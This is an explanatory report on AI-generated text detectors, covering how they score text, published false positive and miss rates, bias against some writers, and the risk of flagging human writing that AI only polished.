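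The same uncertainty arises within a single long document, which detectors often score in separate windows of text. Suppose an author legitimately polished all 20 windows of a paper with AI, and the detector wrongly flags 3.1% of such windows. The chance that it flags at least half the paper is less than one in a billion if the errors are independent, but 3.1% if it always flags either all the windows or none. Saha and colleagues, whose reviews mostly fit in one window, say they have no evidence on whether errors within a document are independent.

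### Ways to make a flag worth more

Defenders of detectors first argue that the good ones now make very few mistakes. Isley and colleagues' figures support this for essays written before ChatGPT, where Pangram's strict setting wrongly flagged at least one essay from only 0.3% of applicants, on average. But this evidence concerns *f*ₕ, which the table above already sets to zero. To reach a predictive value of 95% when 85% of authors use AI legitimately, a detector would need an *f*ₐ of about 0.3%, a tenth of the lower published figure.

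A low *f*ₐ is more plausible for a test that responds to the misuse itself. Braun and colleagues make almost invisible changes to the images in multiple-choice questions to steer AI assistants towards particular wrong answers. A student who copies from an assistant throughout will reproduce the pattern, while one who asks it to explain a concept and then works out the answers has no reason to. Braun and colleagues estimate that the method catches at least 95% of blind copying and flags fewer than 8 in 10,000 genuine students. At those rates, at least 92% of flags would be correct if 1% of students copied, and at least 98% if 5% did. If the false positive rate were 2%, these shares would fall to 32% and 71%. The estimated false positive rate depends on teachers' estimates of how often genuine students would choose the planted wrong answers, so it needs checking on real classes.

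An institution can also require a higher score before it acts. This lowers both *t* and the false positive rates, so it raises the predictive value only if false flags fall proportionally more than correct ones. That can happen with unaided writing. In Isley and colleagues' 2020 essays, moving from the loosest to the strictest definition of a GPTZero flag cut false positives from 1.4% to 0.1%. The gain may be small for AI-edited writing. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 on recent abstracts, the share of light rewrites it flagged fell only from 85% to 80%. A detector that responds to a model's wording will score permitted rewriting just as high, because the rewritten text contains that wording too.

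Further evidence can do more, because the likelihood ratios of independent evidence multiply. In the table's worst case, a flag leaves an 8% chance of wrongdoing. Raising that to 50% takes other evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11, and raising it to 95% takes a ratio of about 210. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) tested whether the timing of someone's writing shows that they delegated the work to AI. Its method classed at most 0.5% of real work as delegated, including work with permitted AI help. If such a method caught even half of the delegated essays, its ratio would be 100, enough to raise 8% to 90%. However, the paper says that a flag can open a conversation but can't support a finding of misconduct, and that the method misses writers who accept nearly all of a model's prose in small pieces.

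A second detector adds little evidence if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors examined 91 essays by non-native English speakers, all human-written, and wrongly flagged 61% on average. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, when independent errors would have led them to agree on only about three. Detectors don't share every error, since Park and colleagues found that the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in comparing agreement between detectors to agreement between phrenologists. But multiplying the detectors' likelihood ratios as if their errors were independent would overstate the evidence.

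Flags are worth most where misuse is common and the rule forbids AI altogether. The programme that Isley and colleagues studied made applicants attest that they had not used generative AI, yet in 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of them. In the years before ChatGPT, it had flagged at most 1.4% of applicants. At that rate, false flags would have affected at most about 1.4% of the 2025 applicants, so roughly 97% or more of those flagged had probably submitted AI-written text. Because the ban covered all generative AI, *f*ₐ doesn't enter the calculation.

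This also weakens one of Bassett and colleagues' main objections, that nobody can interpret a flag because the base rate in a real class is unknowable. The overall share of work that a detector flags limits how many of the flags can be false, if the institution knows the false positive rate for work like its own. Where some AI use is allowed, that means knowing *f*ₐ, which is much harder to measure because few institutions have a collection of work that they know students used AI only to polish.

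### What each mistake costs

The predictive value a flag needs depends on what the institution will do with it. Let *F* be the harm of penalising an innocent person, *M* the harm of letting a violation pass, and *p* the probability that the flagged person broke the rule. A penalty does more good than harm on average if *p·M* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*F*, or equivalently if *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 90% if penalising an innocent person is nine times as harmful as missing a violation.

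Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which in effect requires a more than 50% chance that the student is guilty. Bassett and colleagues argue that detector results can never meet this standard because the base rate is unknown, but their own example suggests that a rough estimate can be enough. For a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, they calculate that a flag is correct 97.5%, 90.9% and 47.6% of the time at base rates of 30%, 10% and 1%. The figure exceeds 50% whenever the base rate is above about 1.1%, so a university could be very unsure of the base rate and still know whether a flag meets the standard. It is harder to know whether the 1% false positive rate holds for students who used AI in permitted ways.

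Only the 97% value in the table would clear a 90% threshold. A flag worth 65% satisfies the balance of probabilities, but a university that punished people on that basis alone would be wrong in 35 of every 100 cases. A flag worth 8% might still justify something as minor as a friendly question, but in that case the detector flags 59% of all authors, so the university might as well question everyone.

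The same reasoning shows how far to loosen a threshold. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia consider a conference with 20,000 submissions, 1% of which break its rule, and a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 160 violators and 198 compliant authors. If the organisers let the false positive rate rise to 5%, it flags 990 compliant authors. Even if the looser setting caught all 40 violators that the stricter one missed, it would add about 20 false accusations for each one. The change would be worthwhile only if missing a violator were at least 20 times as bad as accusing an innocent author.

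Missed violations harm people too, such as honest students competing for the same places or readers who rely on fabricated citations. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia observe that a university may care most about false accusations and a journal about false references that get published, so one threshold won't suit both. They recommend a range of responses, from a request for clarification up to a sanction, with stronger evidence needed at each step. They also want detectors to be able to report "insufficient evidence", because most guesses about short texts will be wrong where violations are rare.

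Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions choose a cap on false positives, such as 0.5%, and then set the detector to catch as much as it can within that cap. This is easier than estimating the harm of a false accusation, but the cap protects only people whose kind of work was used to measure the false positive rate. In Karr and colleagues' test on older abstracts, Pangram flagged none of the originals, which would meet even a cap of zero, but it flagged 64% of the light rewrites. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would instead measure the false positive rate on work produced in every way the rule permits, and have the institution commit to a limit before it sees any cases.

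## How text detectors work and how often they are wrong

The error rates in the calculations above come from published tests, whose results vary widely. On one collection of manuscripts written before ChatGPT, some detectors flagged almost none and others flagged almost all. Much of the variation comes from what each detector measures and where its users set the cutoff between human and AI text.

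### Measuring how predictable the words are

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. The simplest detectors run a finished text through a model and average the log-probabilities of the tokens it contains. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so predictable text counts as a sign of AI. The usual measure is log-perplexity, which is high when the model predicted the text badly. For a text of *L* tokens it is

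log PPL = −(1/*L*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ*),

where *p*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token after reading the earlier ones. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detection methods, a text begins with "President", and the model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. If the next word is "Joe", it adds 1.0 to the sum (−ln 0.37). A word with a probability of 1% would add 4.6.

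AI-generated text can also be unpredictable when the prompt is unusual. *DACTYL* (2025) repeats a well-known example in which GPT-4 writes about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Those words rarely occur together, so a detector without access to the prompt may classify the text as human. A detector may also classify a person's plain writing about a routine subject as AI-generated.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) reduces this problem by comparing each word with the others that could have stood in its place:

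*d* = Σ(log *p*(*xᵢ*) − *μᵢ*) / √(Σ*σᵢ*²).

Here *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a word drawn at random from a model's predictions for position *i*. Suppose that after "President" another 28 words share the remaining probability, at 1% each. The mean is then −2.24 and the standard deviation 1.52, so "Joe" scores 0.82 and any of the 28 rarer words scores −1.56. A long run of choices like "Joe" produces a high total, which suggests AI. Where every possible word is unlikely, as in parts of the capybara story, *μᵢ* is also low, so a word's rarity alone no longer suggests a human author.

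The paper calls this score conditional probability curvature. An older method, DetectGPT, made slightly altered copies of a text and checked whether the model gave them lower probabilities, which would mean the original was at a peak in probability. Fast-DetectGPT replaces the copies with the word-by-word comparison and runs 340 times faster.

Binoculars, the method that *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) introduced, uses two similar models. As *CrisisFake* (2026) implements it, the score is

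*B* = Σ log *q*(*xᵢ*) / Σᵢ Σᵥ *pᵢ*(*v*) log *qᵢ*(*v*),

where *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities and *v* runs over every token they know. The top measures how badly *q* predicted the actual words, and the bottom measures how badly it would have predicted words chosen by *p*. A low ratio suggests AI, because the words were more predictable than the context required. Suppose that, per token, the top and bottom come to 3.0 and 4.0 for the capybara story and 2.5 each for someone's paragraph about the weather. Log-perplexity alone makes the capybara story look more human, but its ratio of 0.75, against 1 for the weather, points the right way.

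Both methods depend on the models inside them. *SPADE* (2026) ran each method with three pairs of models, so two studies that report results for "Binoculars" may have tested different detectors.

### Training on human texts and their AI counterparts

The leading commercial detectors are classifiers, which learn the difference from examples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, describe a simple version. They took RoBERTa, a small language model, and trained it on 3,164 scientific abstracts that people had written and one AI rewrite of each. Such a classifier outputs a score *s* between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it to reduce the average of

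−[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)],

where *y* is 1 for an AI text and 0 for a human one. Confident mistakes cost the most. A human text that scores 0.99 adds 4.6 to the total, and one that scores 0.6 adds 0.9.

According to Saha and colleagues, Pangram trains its classifier on human texts paired with AI texts that closely match them. The pairing keeps the classifier from relying on differences unrelated to who wrote the text. If all the human examples were film reviews and all the AI examples were essays, it could separate them by genre and would then flag human essays. Pangram also uses negative mining, searching for human texts that the classifier gets wrong and training on those too.

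Nobody can easily say which features of a text produced a classifier's score. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, point out that a plagiarism checker can show the source it matched, but a detector gives an accused student nothing to check.

### What a percentage does and doesn't mean

The percentage a detector gives a text is a score on the company's own scale. GPTZero, for example, estimates separate probabilities that a document is human, AI-written or mixed, and reports the most likely of the three. Isley and colleagues note that its "AI written" category includes human text that an AI system has rewritten, so a high score in that category doesn't mean that AI supplied the ideas or even wrote the first draft.

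Companies also advertise accuracy figures for whole test sets. Karr and colleagues collected several, including 99.98% for Pangram on AI-generated text and 99.39% for GPTZero on a collection from many fields. Accuracy normally means the share of all test texts that a detector classifies correctly, so it depends on the mix of AI and human texts. If 90% of the texts came from AI, a detector that flagged everything would be 90% accurate. Pangram's figure covers only AI texts, so it is a detection rate, and readers also need the false positive rate to interpret it.

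Researchers often report a third number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Because the AUROC averages over every cutoff, a detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the strict cutoffs that matter most when someone faces an accusation.

### Commercial detectors on ordinary prose

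Jabarian and Imas ran the best-known independent comparison. They gathered 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then wrote a passage matching each one in subject and length. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Detector | Human passages flagged, cutoff 0.5 | AI passages missed, cutoff 0.5 | AI passages missed if at most 0.5% of human ones may be flagged | AI passages missed if at most 1% may be flagged |
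| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The last two columns apply the cap on false positives that Jabarian and Imas propose. Each company scales its scores differently, so a 1% cap means the same thing for every detector but a cutoff of 0.5 doesn't. The results also depend on which cap is chosen. GPTZero does almost as well as Pangram under a 1% cap but is useless under a 0.5% cap, even though its AUROC was at least 0.96 for every combination of genre and model. It gave about 14 human passages scores above 0.9, so raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 cleared none of them. A cutoff high enough to clear them would have missed the AI passages too.

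The capped figures make the detectors look somewhat more accurate than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose each cutoff using the same passages on which they then measured the errors. The sample is also too small to confirm very strict caps. Zero errors in 1,992 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. To confirm a rate of 0.01% or lower, a university would need to test roughly 30,000 human texts with no false flags. The human passages came from public datasets, which detector companies may have used in training, and none were student essays.

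Larger samples nonetheless support the low false-positive rates for the best detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts published in the journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version, Pangram 4, flagged two of 20,100 old web pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 older texts. Isley and colleagues found that Pangram wrongly gave its strict "AI" label to at most 0.1% of pre-ChatGPT admissions essays in any year, and GPTZero wrongly gave its high-confidence label to at most 0.3%.

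OriginalityAI's record is less consistent. It flagged few human passages in Jabarian and Imas's test, but *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that it was biased towards labelling text AI-generated and ranked it below Pangram and GPTZero.

Results for the open RoBERTa detector, which OpenAI trained to recognise its 2019 model GPT-2, conflict even more. It flagged 95% of human passages in Jabarian and Imas's test, but a version of it flagged 1.7% of the almost 60,000 Reddit posts that Chambers and Kelley tested. The texts differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Some of the researchers may have read the model's two output labels the wrong way round. Swapping the labels would turn 95% into 5%. Until someone resolves the conflict, the 95% figure is weak evidence against detectors in general.

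### Open detectors on old posts

Low error rates on edited prose may not carry over to casual writing. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) tested research detectors on social media comments from 2019, when almost nobody was posting AI-written text, so nearly every flag must be false. On three Reddit forums, Binoculars flagged 15–21% of comments and RADAR, a trained classifier, flagged 40–73%.

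Two other detectors, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster, show that a false positive rate can be much higher on new data than on the data used to develop the detector. RAIDAR has an LLM rewrite a text and counts the changes, on the theory that the LLM will alter AI text less. Dutta and colleagues set both detectors to flag 1% of human texts in the development data. On the Reddit forums, RAIDAR then flagged 9–18% of the 2019 comments and Ghostbuster flagged 13–18%. Retraining RAIDAR on its own false positives helped only modestly, cutting its false positive rate on comments about Fox News videos from 14.8% to 9.3%.

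Old texts can also correct estimates of how much AI writing a site contains. Binoculars flagged 15.2% of comments on a forum for Democrats in 2019 and 15.1% in 2024, so the 2024 figure is not evidence of a sizeable share of AI text.

Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to penalise liberal and Black users. RADAR fits this pattern, flagging 73% of comments on a forum called BlackPeopleTwitter and 40% on one for Republicans. Ghostbuster did the opposite, flagging 12.5% on BlackPeopleTwitter and 18% on the Republican forum. A platform would need to check its own detector, since detectors can be biased in different directions. The audit included no commercial detector.

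### Writers whose first language isn't English

The most-quoted evidence of bias comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues. In its experiment, mentioned in the previous section, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one of the seven flagged nearly 98% of the essays, while the detectors rarely misclassified essays by native speakers. One explanation is that people who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases, which makes their text more predictable and so lowers its perplexity.

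The experiment gave good reason to distrust the detectors of early 2023, but it doesn't measure the error rates of detectors that companies have since rebuilt. Papers from 2026, including those by Chambers and Kelley and by Nakajima and Mizuno, still cite it as evidence about detectors in general. Newer evidence is more reassuring. Chambers and Kelley report that Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words, though this is the company's account of its own product. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate among applicants who had taken an English test such as TOEFL, but those applicants were applying to a competitive master's programme and probably wrote better English than many students who struggle with the language.

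Comparing manuscripts before and after professional editing, as Park and colleagues did, holds the author and subject constant while the English changes. Their manuscripts came from Wordvice, a company whose native-speaking editors correct academic English. On the 104,752 manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates of five of the 13 detectors were:

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
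| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-rank (how high each word stands in the model's predictions) | 100% | 100% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE (a trained classifier) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Correction by native speakers more than halved MAGE's rate but raised Fast-DetectGPT's by a quarter, so the detectors are not simply penalising non-native English. Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes wording more predictable, so detectors that score predictability become more likely to label the text as AI-written, while classifiers respond to other features of the prose.

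The range of false positive rates, from 0% to 100%, is less informative than it looks. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. At that cutoff, the detector that averages log-probabilities flagged any text with a perplexity below about 148. The manuscripts' average score implies a perplexity of around 20, so the cutoff was far too loose to distinguish between texts, and the detector flagged almost all of them. The study also included no AI-written texts, so a detector could get a false positive rate of 0% by never flagging anything. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Binoculars, with a cutoff that flagged 1% of human abstracts, missed more than two-thirds of AI rewrites from every model.

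Two of the paper's tables also give different rates for RADAR for the same period, 88.3% and 75.8%. Park and colleagues tested no commercial detector, and one of the three authors works for Wordvice, which has an interest in how detectors treat edited manuscripts. The study is good evidence that style affects scores, but it doesn't measure the risk to a student whose university uses Pangram or Turnitin.

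Similar worries apply to other groups with unusual writing styles. Chambers and Kelley compared posts from Reddit forums for autistic people with posts from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the old OpenAI detector flagged 1.7% of posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of posts from the general ones. The difference was statistically significant, though both rates are low and the forum is only a rough guide to who is autistic. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a current commercial detector.

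### New models and missed AI text

How often detectors miss AI text has become harder to predict than how often they wrongly flag human text, because companies keep releasing new models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, reduce each of 4,000 *PNAS* abstracts to key points and write a new abstract from them. The new abstracts described human research in the model's words. A classifier trained on one model's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of that model's other rewrites while flagging 1% of human abstracts. Classifiers trained only on rewrites by the same company's earlier models usually caught more than 85% of a model's rewrites, but they caught 27% of GPT-5's and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model.

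These two models' vocabularies also differed most from their predecessors'. Across all pairs of models, the more the vocabularies differed, the worse a classifier trained on one model did on the other. Classifiers trained on the latest GPT-5 models also caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites, so a journal can't retrain its detector on new models alone.

Adding a separate classifier for each model isn't a solution, because the false positives add up. Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 classifiers each flagged about 1% of human abstracts, but together they flagged 11.9%. A single classifier trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged 0.8%, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

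Pangram also kept false positives low but missed AI text. It flagged only one of the 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 80% for Muse-Glimmer. Newer models were not consistently harder to detect. Pangram retired the tested version in September 2026. Its successor may do better, but a buyer can't assume so without a test on current models. Language also affects detection. Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English AI texts in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, and the open detector caught 36%. Rewriting AI text can also defeat detectors.

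### Whether detection has a theoretical limit

Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that detection must fail as models come to write more like people. The argument, as Dutta and colleagues summarise it, depends on total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest gap, across all sets of texts, between the probability that a model's text falls in the set and the probability that a person's does. It is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do and 1 if the two never produce the same text.

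The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. At a false positive rate of *f*, the detection rate is therefore at most *f* + TV, or 1 if that is smaller. Averaging this limit over every *f* from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance between human and AI text were 0.1, no detector could have an AUROC above 0.595, and one that flagged 1% of human texts could catch at most 11% of AI texts. More computing power or better training would not raise either limit.

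Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that TV depends on how much text the detector has to work with. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 50% of people's. Given a single sentence, a detector that relied on this phrase and flagged 1% of human sentences would catch only 1.2% of AI ones. With 100 independent sentences from the same source it would catch about 37%, and with 400 about 95%. The amount of text needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates, so if the model's rate fell to 55%, the detector would need about four times as many sentences.

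The two arguments are compatible. A small difference between human and AI text makes short passages nearly impossible to classify, but any difference becomes detectable with enough text. The reply's weak point is its assumption that sentences are independent. A person who favours a model's turns of phrase will use them on every page, so a longer essay may only increase the detector's confidence score for the wrong answer.

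Recent experiments show that the limit isn't yet the main obstacle to detecting AI-written texts as long as an abstract. A detection rate can't exceed the false positive rate by more than TV, so Nakajima and Mizuno's results for classifiers trained on the right model imply a TV of about 0.98 or higher for most of the 23 models. Abstracts from those models were still quite unlike those scientists published before 2019. The classifiers failed on text from models they hadn't been trained on, which reflects a gap in their training rather than a mathematical limit.

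Short texts come closer to the limit. For Amazon reviews by Claude Opus 4, GPTZero's AUROC was 0.96 overall and 0.93 for reviews of under 50 words, and OriginalityAI gave no score for some texts that short. The limit would also tighten if people began to write more like chatbots, since TV measures the distance between human and chatbot writing, which shrinks when either becomes more like the other.

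## What detectors do with human writing that AI has edited

A detector that separates human texts from AI texts almost perfectly can still misclassify a text that is part human and part AI. This matters for rules that allow AI only for polishing, because an institution enforcing them has to catch people who had a model write for them and leave alone those who only had it fix their prose.

### Peer reviews at graded levels of AI help

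Saha and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how detectors handle human writing that AI has edited. They took 3,499 peer reviews that people wrote for computer-science conferences between 2013 and 2017, and had models produce versions with different amounts of AI help, for a total of 50,156 reviews. For a polished review, the model saw only the human review and was told to improve its grammar, flow and clarity while keeping the technical content. For an expanded review, it worked from the paper and a list of the reviewer's main points. For a generated review, it got the paper and the conference's guidelines, sometimes with general advice on reviewing.

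The figures below are the shares of reviews that each detector labelled "AI". The AI-assisted reviews come from the harder part of the collection, which used five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several prompts.

| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person wrote it unaided | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
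| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model generated it from the paper, guidelines and advice | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| A model generated it from the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Pangram caught 98.3% of the generated reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8%. The open detectors did worse. Fast-DetectGPT caught about 70% and flagged 4.6% of the polished reviews, while Binoculars caught only about 22% but flagged almost no polished reviews.

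Both commercial detectors can also label a review "Mixed". Pangram labeled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human" and about 22% "Mixed", while GPTZero labeled 10.5% "Human" and about 86% "Mixed". Counting only "AI" as a flag gives reviewers the benefit of the doubt. A conference that bans LLMs altogether would have to count "Mixed" too, and would still miss three in four polishers with Pangram and one in ten with GPTZero. Pangram also labeled only 5.8% of the expanded reviews "Mixed", even though the label fits them best, because a person supplied the main points and a model supplied the rest.

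An honest reviewer's risk of being flagged as AI also depends on which model polished the review. Pangram gave the label "AI" to 0.5% of the reviews that GPT-5 polished and 5.5% of those that Qwen-3-30B polished. GPTZero's rate was lowest for GPT-5, at 1.3%, and highest for Qwen-3-30B, at 9.2%.

The 3% figures in the table apply to careful polishing under strict prompts. Saha and colleagues discarded any reviews that had grown by more than a quarter and checked by hand that the flagged ones had gained no technical content, so the 3% are false positives. They found that models often added new content when given looser prompts, such as one that set a word limit longer than the draft. In one example, the "polished" review recommended rejecting the paper and asked for more ablation studies (experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes), neither of which is in the passage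 they quote from the original. Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews from such prompts "AI". Some of those flags are reasonable, since the model had contributed to the assessment, even if the reviewer never meant it to.

They also tested Pangram on other permitted kinds of help. When they added instructions such as "use British English" and "use short sentences" to the polishing prompt, Pangram still labeled 2.4% of reviews "AI". To imitate a reviewer who writes in another language, they translated English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back, using a different translator in each direction. Pangram labeled between about 1% and 4.5% of these reviews "AI", depending on the combination. They also accepted every suggestion that the writing assistant Grammarly made on 100 reviews. Pangram labeled 89 "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true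 rate of almost 3%, so this is only weak evidence that Grammarly is safer than a chatbot.

A reviewer worried about detection might run a polished review through a humanizer, a program that rewrites text to get past detectors. In the easier part of the collection, humanizing raised the share of polished reviews that GPTZero labelled "AI" from 3.0% to 65.6%, while Pangram's rate barely changed.

Saha and colleagues also tried to improve detection by using information available to a conference. They generated 45 AI reviews of each paper and measured how closely a submitted review resembled them, but classifiers based on this similarity misjudged at least 4% of polished reviews. A classifier they trained on peer reviews did better, flagging 1.4% of polished reviews and 99.9% of expanded ones. However, when they left Qwen-3-30B out of the training data, it flagged 11.5% of the reviews that Qwen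 had polished, and a conference can't know in advance which models its reviewers will use.

Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce rules that allow LLMs only for polishing. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a 3% false positive rate could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That total assumes every reviewer polished with an LLM and did nothing worse, so the real number would be smaller, but even a third of it would be far too many for automatic penalties. The conclusion is too strong if enforcement can include a person investigating each flag. A detector that flags 98% of generated reviews and 3% of polished ones is useful for choosing which reviews to examine, provided the examiner can then find evidence other than the flag. Saha and colleagues also note that guilty reviewers can now cite the study's findings to claim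 innocence.

### Why another study found much higher rates

Karr and colleagues got far worse results. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 306 scientific abstracts from 2013–2015 without seeing the articles. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the rewrites and GPTZero flagged 37.6%, though neither flagged any of the originals. When Gemini instead wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero flagged 84%.

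Karr and colleagues offer two readings of these numbers. On Reading A, a rewritten abstract is AI text, so 64.4% is a detection rate and Pangram's mistakes are the 35.6% it missed. On Reading B, the abstract is still a person's work that a model helped to phrase, and 64.4% is the share of such authors whom a flag would put at risk. A school that bans all generative AI would adopt Reading A. One that allows help with grammar but forbids ghostwriting falls between the two and would need evidence of how the author worked.

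The paper warns that comparing error rates across the two readings would be a category error, but its best-known claim comes close to doing that. After a humanizer reworked the AI texts, the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them, and the paper concludes that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than evasion does. But the humanizer also cut the flag rate on the lightly rewritten older abstracts to 3.3%. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of using a humanizer. Among authors who don't use one, those who have a model write the whole abstract still face a higher risk than those who have it make light edits.

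Pangram's rate for edited text is about 20 times higher here than in the peer-review study, and several differences could contribute:

| | Saha and colleagues | Karr and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts | Peer reviews of about 350 words | Abstracts of about 180 words |
| Instruction to the model | Improve the language and preserve the content | Make it sound better and more human-like, with at least some changes |
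| Editing model | Five models | Gemini 3 Flash |
| What counts as a flag | The label "AI" | A score of at least 0.5 |
| Pangram version | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The instruction probably matters most. The prompt asked Gemini for text that sounds "more human-like", which an author who wanted only the grammar fixed wouldn't request, and it didn't tell Gemini to preserve the content. Karr and colleagues describe the editing as closer to light generative rewriting than to grammar correction. They don't report how many words Gemini changed, so the extent of the edits is unclear. In the peer-review study, weaker instructions raised Pangram's rate from about 3% to about 20%, which is a large part of the gap but not all of it.

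Flag rates also depend on what counts as a flag. If Saha and colleagues had counted "Mixed" as well as "AI", their rates for polished reviews would have been 25% for Pangram and 90% for GPTZero. A stricter threshold would still have flagged many of the rewritten abstracts, because at least a quarter of the rewrites from 2013–2015 got a Pangram score that rounds to 1.000. Even the strictest cutoff would have flagged about eight times the share that Saha and colleagues found.

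Length is a less likely explanation, since a shorter text gives a detector less evidence and should make it less confident. The academic field has some effect. Among more recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 92% of the light rewrites in theology and 70% in computer science. But all the peer reviews came from computer science too, and 70% is still far above 3%. The editing model could explain more, given the tenfold range among the five that Saha and colleagues used. Neither study tested whether the Pangram version made a difference.

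The 3% figure is a fair estimate of the false positive rate when a writer tells a model to leave the content alone, but the rate can reach 64% when the writer tells it to make the text better. A university should therefore not treat either figure as the false positive rate for permitted editing.

### How light a "light" edit is

Other studies asked models for edits of a stated size. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested 12 detectors on roughly 14,700 polished texts. Five models had produced these by polishing 300 human texts at 11 levels, from "extremely minor" changes to rewriting 75% of the words. Individual detectors flagged from 10% to 75% of the texts that GPT-4o had minimally polished. Many detectors also failed to tell small edits from large ones. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, flagged 10.1% of texts after a requested edit of 1% and 9.6% after a requested edit of 75%.

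Saha and Feizi found that detectors more often flagged text polished by older and smaller models. After "extremely minor" polishing by Llama 2 7B, an old and weak model, Pangram flagged 43% of texts and GPTZero 65%. Saha and Feizi suggest that newer models write more like people. Another possible explanation is that Llama 2 rewrote more than it was asked to. The researchers discarded any result whose meaning had drifted too far from the original, and the final collection includes only 744 of Llama 2's 1,200 attempts at the four degrees of polishing described in words, compared with 1,152 of GPT-4o's. Abstracts had the lowest average flag rate of the six kinds of text, which is evidence against the idea that they are especially easy to misjudge.

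An Arabic version of the experiment shows how much a model's edits can differ from those requested. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) had ten models polish 400 news and blog articles, and tested OriginalityAI on 100 of them. The detector correctly classed 92% of the originals as human, but only 12% after Mistral or Gemma-3 was asked for a 10% polish.

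They also measured how many words each polished article shared with its original, using the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words in both texts divided by the number in either. If a model replaces *k* of *n* distinct words, the similarity is

*J* = (*n* − *k*) / (*n* + *k*), which gives *k*/*n* = (1 − *J*) / (1 + *J*).

An edit that actually replaced 10% of the words would give a similarity of 0.82. Gemma-3's average was 0.45, which implies that it replaced about 38% of the words.

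| Model asked to polish 10% | Share of words replaced | Still classed as human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (originals) | 0% | 92% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 6% | 90% |
| LLaMA-4 17B | 21% | 71% |
| Mistral | 21% | 12% |
| Gemma-3 | 38% | 12% |

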